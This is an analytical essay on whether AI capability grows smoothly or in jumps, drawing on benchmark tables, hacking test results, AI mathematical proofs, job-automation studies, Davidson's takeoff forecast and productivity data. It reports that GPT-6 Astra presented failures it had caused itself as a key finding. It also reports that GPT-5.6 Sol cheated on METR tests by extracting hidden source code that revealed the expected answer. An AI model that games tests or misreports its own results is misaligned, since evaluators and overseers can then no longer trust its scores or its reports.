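Other tests give context for the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. The table's index values come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The computer-use scores come from OpenAI, and the graded hacking scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

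| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Attacks on real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Attacks on real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Attacks on real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| AISI's hardest network | never | every completed run |

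The same change of model slightly improved broad ability, roughly doubled success on several of the hacking tests, and turned certain failure on AISI's network into certain success. Each network or program may have its own threshold. A test with many targets averages over those thresholds, so its score rises more gradually. Neither model succeeded against the elite targets, though some later model presumably would.

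These results don't establish the exact shape of the curve for AISI's network, because the comparison includes no models between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A model halfway between them might have succeeded half the time. The critical level also depends on the target. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The same method did not work on Chrome.

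Forecasters had some warning that models' hacking ability was rising quickly, but they underestimated the pace. AISI measures models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

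The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyber attack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's claim that one change to a mind can improve its ability in many fields, including ones nobody was selecting for. Christiano's argument for smooth progress is also weaker for skills that developers are not deliberately pursuing.

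### Open problems in mathematics

AI's mathematical achievements also came in quick succession. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took less than about three days to prove a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The same month, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

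Famous open problems are an especially strict test, because people have already solved the easier ones. Suppose problems range in difficulty from 1 to 100, and people have solved all those up to 90. A system that starts at zero and gains ten levels a year solves no open problem for nine years, then solves all that remain in the tenth. Its ability rises at a constant rate throughout, but its success is sudden because only the problems above level 90 were still open.

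The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a steadier picture of the same period.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in nearly a straight line. Extending that line from Claude Fable 5 gives about 168 for November 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored around six points above that. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, this is a jump of about five months' progress, far smaller than the jump of more than five years in computer chess in 2007. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress, but note that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

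The line did become steeper in 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Epoch links the change to models that reason at length before answering and to greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This change in training therefore raised the pace of progress in many fields at once, without a large immediate jump in the index.

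Like IQ, the index has no natural unit, so whether the line is straight depends on the scale Epoch chose. The index is good evidence that the leading models did not leap far ahead of their predecessors on the tests it covers, but a ten-point gain can be worth much more at one level than at another.

There may also be a bottleneck once proofs become numerous. The written version of the Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it by 12 November. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) argues that checking has become the scarce input. A computer can verify that such a proof is correct far faster than people can understand it well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

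### Whole jobs

Doing a job takes more than passing separate tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

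This does not mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because they may have met the easier requirements first. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

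Hong (2026) tested six newer models three weeks later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index. A model can therefore lead on general tests and still be unable to take over this work.

Neither model does Epoch's work perfectly. Hong and colleagues say that imperfect results can still be helpful, but that a person has to find and fix each mistake. They expect the economic effect to grow as AI passes 100% on more tasks. AI has already done so on a basic chart-making task, which they removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step. At Epoch, then, AI seems to become valuable by passing many small thresholds, one for each task.

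How close AI seems to replacing professionals depends greatly on the tasks used to test it. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the expert's in nearly half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the same year, used 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best system completed 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

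The best public models have gained more than 20 points on Epoch's index since those results, so both figures now serve mainly as baselines. If value rises by degrees, the share of freelance projects that AI can complete should grow steadily from 2.5%. If most projects require about the same ability, the share should stay low and then rise very quickly.

Another way to compare AI with jobs is by time horizon, which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures on software tasks. Epoch found that METR's results also show progress speeding up, by 40% from October 2024. But the tests are getting harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs. A model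 that exploits a flaw in a test may score highly without doing work an employer would pay for.

A steadily growing horizon could still have sudden effects on particular jobs. At AISI's later rate for hacking, models would need 14 months to go from tasks that take an expert one hour to tasks that take eight. A job made up entirely of day-long tasks would change little for most of that time, then become much easier to automate.

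Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is on a particular task. Econlib, an economics website, explains a model by Gans in which an AI's knowledge consists of known points with gaps between them, and more computing power shrinks the average gap. Large gaps cause a disproportionate share of users' problems. Suppose one gap has length 1 and another has length 9. The average length is 5, but nine in ten questions fall in the larger gap, so the average question falls in a gap of length 8.2. Users therefore encounter more errors than the average quality suggests, which gives businesses a reason to keep having people check the AI's work even as scores rise.

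Better models are also worth more for some tasks than for others. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the cost of Fable 5.2. These are commentators' judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the idea that further improvement now adds little value for easy work and still adds a lot for hard work.

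### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a forecast published in early 2023, Davidson made the disagreement about jobs measurable by asking how much more it would take to train an AI that could do all human jobs than one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He measured this gap in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. An AI "could do" a job if it was capable enough in principle, even if no firm had yet adapted it to the job or given it a robot body.

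Astral Codex Ten explains how Davidson estimated the gap in training compute between an AI that can do 20% of jobs and a human-level AI. An earlier forecast had put the training of a human-level AI at about 10^35 operations, compared with about 10^24 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was still far from doing 20% of jobs, so the gap had to be smaller than the eleven factors of ten between these numbers, and Davidson set its upper limit at nine. He set the lower limit at one because people of low ability might be able to do 20% of jobs, and human brains differ in computing power by less than one factor of ten. He considered values around four factors of ten most likely.

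If effective computing power grows tenfold each year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross. Davidson expects it to take about three years because AI would attract more investment and speed up AI research in the meantime. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one, so a laboratory that had just trained a human-level system could run perhaps 100 million copies of it. He estimates that those copies might double the efficiency of AI software in about a month, compared with roughly two years for today's researchers.

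Davidson also includes bottlenecks. At the strength he assumes, unlimited AI work on a share *f* of tasks, with the human work on the rest unchanged, multiplies output by

1/(1 − *f*)².

Output is then 1.6 times as high when AI does 20% of the tasks, 4 times at 50%, 25 times at 80% and 100 times at 90%. An economy with 20% of its tasks automated would therefore look only moderately different, even if complete automation were three years away. The formula has no threshold, but someone who judged AI by its effects in the early years would badly underestimate its later effects.

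The size of the gap is largely guesswork. Davidson's model also leaves out the possibility of a new method that needs far less computing power, which Byrnes expects. But investment has already grown faster than Davidson thought likely when he guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's potential around 2034. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

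### The economy so far

Systems that fall well short of general human ability already earn large sums. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, when the best public models scored below 148 on Epoch's index. This is strong evidence against the claim that intelligence yields nothing until it reaches the human level. But $10 billion is only about a hundredth of 1% of world output, so someone who believes in a threshold can still argue that these returns were close to zero compared with those above it.

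Field studies show that even early models made some workers more productive. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of customer-support staff by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which access to an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices, but barely helped the most experienced staff. In another experiment, management consultants who used AI for a task beyond its ability were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those working without it. So the same system can improve results substantially on one task and worsen them on another.

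Adoption has been gradual. Gallup found that 13% of American workers used AI daily at the end of 2025 and 16% in the third quarter of 2026. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau figure of about 17% of American firms using AI in March 2026. Fortune put the share in December at a quarter. A McKinsey survey in late 2025 put it far higher, at 88%, mainly because it covers more large companies.

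A rough calculation shows why national productivity might have changed so little. If 16% of workers use AI daily and each becomes 15% more productive, output per worker rises by 2.4%. That is about 0.6% a year over the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The true figure could easily be lower, because the gain in customer support may be larger than in most jobs. Baily and colleagues consider the effect on productivity uncertain, but they see suggestive evidence that AI will raise growth for a long time, because it keeps improving, leads to other inventions and helps with research.

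Low adoption doesn't fully explain the modest gains, because firms may have good reasons not to use AI. It may not yet do their work well enough, or it may speed up only tasks that weren't holding them back. Cho and colleagues emphasise how firms are organised. In their model, a firm's gains depend on the product of two factors, each between 0 and 1, for how well its structure and its incentives suit AI. If both are 0.7, the firm gets only about half of the potential benefit. But they do not measure these factors in real firms.

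Bottlenecks, slow adoption and a threshold that AI has not yet crossed would each leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Firms that already use AI heavily | Effect of a better model | Effect of more time with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | Modest gains | Small, unless it can do the scarce task | Small |
| Slow adoption | Large gains | Gradual | Gains keep growing as firms reorganise |
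| Threshold not yet crossed | Small gains | Sudden gains in many firms | Small |

The customer-support study is evidence against there being a threshold that AI has yet to cross in that job, since an early model already helped. Epoch's experience with charts is closer to the third row, but it covers only one small task. Adoption surveys do little to test the slow-adoption explanation. A company can count as a user if one department has a chatbot, so McKinsey's 88% figure does not show what happens when a firm reorganises its work around AI.

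Prices complicate these comparisons. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 is much cheaper than Fable 5.1, and in Jones's model a machine can be less productive and still be worth using if its price is lower. A burst of adoption after a new release could therefore be due to the new model's price rather than its ability.

Companies that keep using an old model would provide a cleaner test. If their gains continue to grow for several years, slow adoption was probably holding them back. If they gain little until they switch to a better model at the same price, and many then improve at once, a threshold in ability is the more likely explanation. If switching also makes little difference, researchers should look for the task or input that remains scarce.
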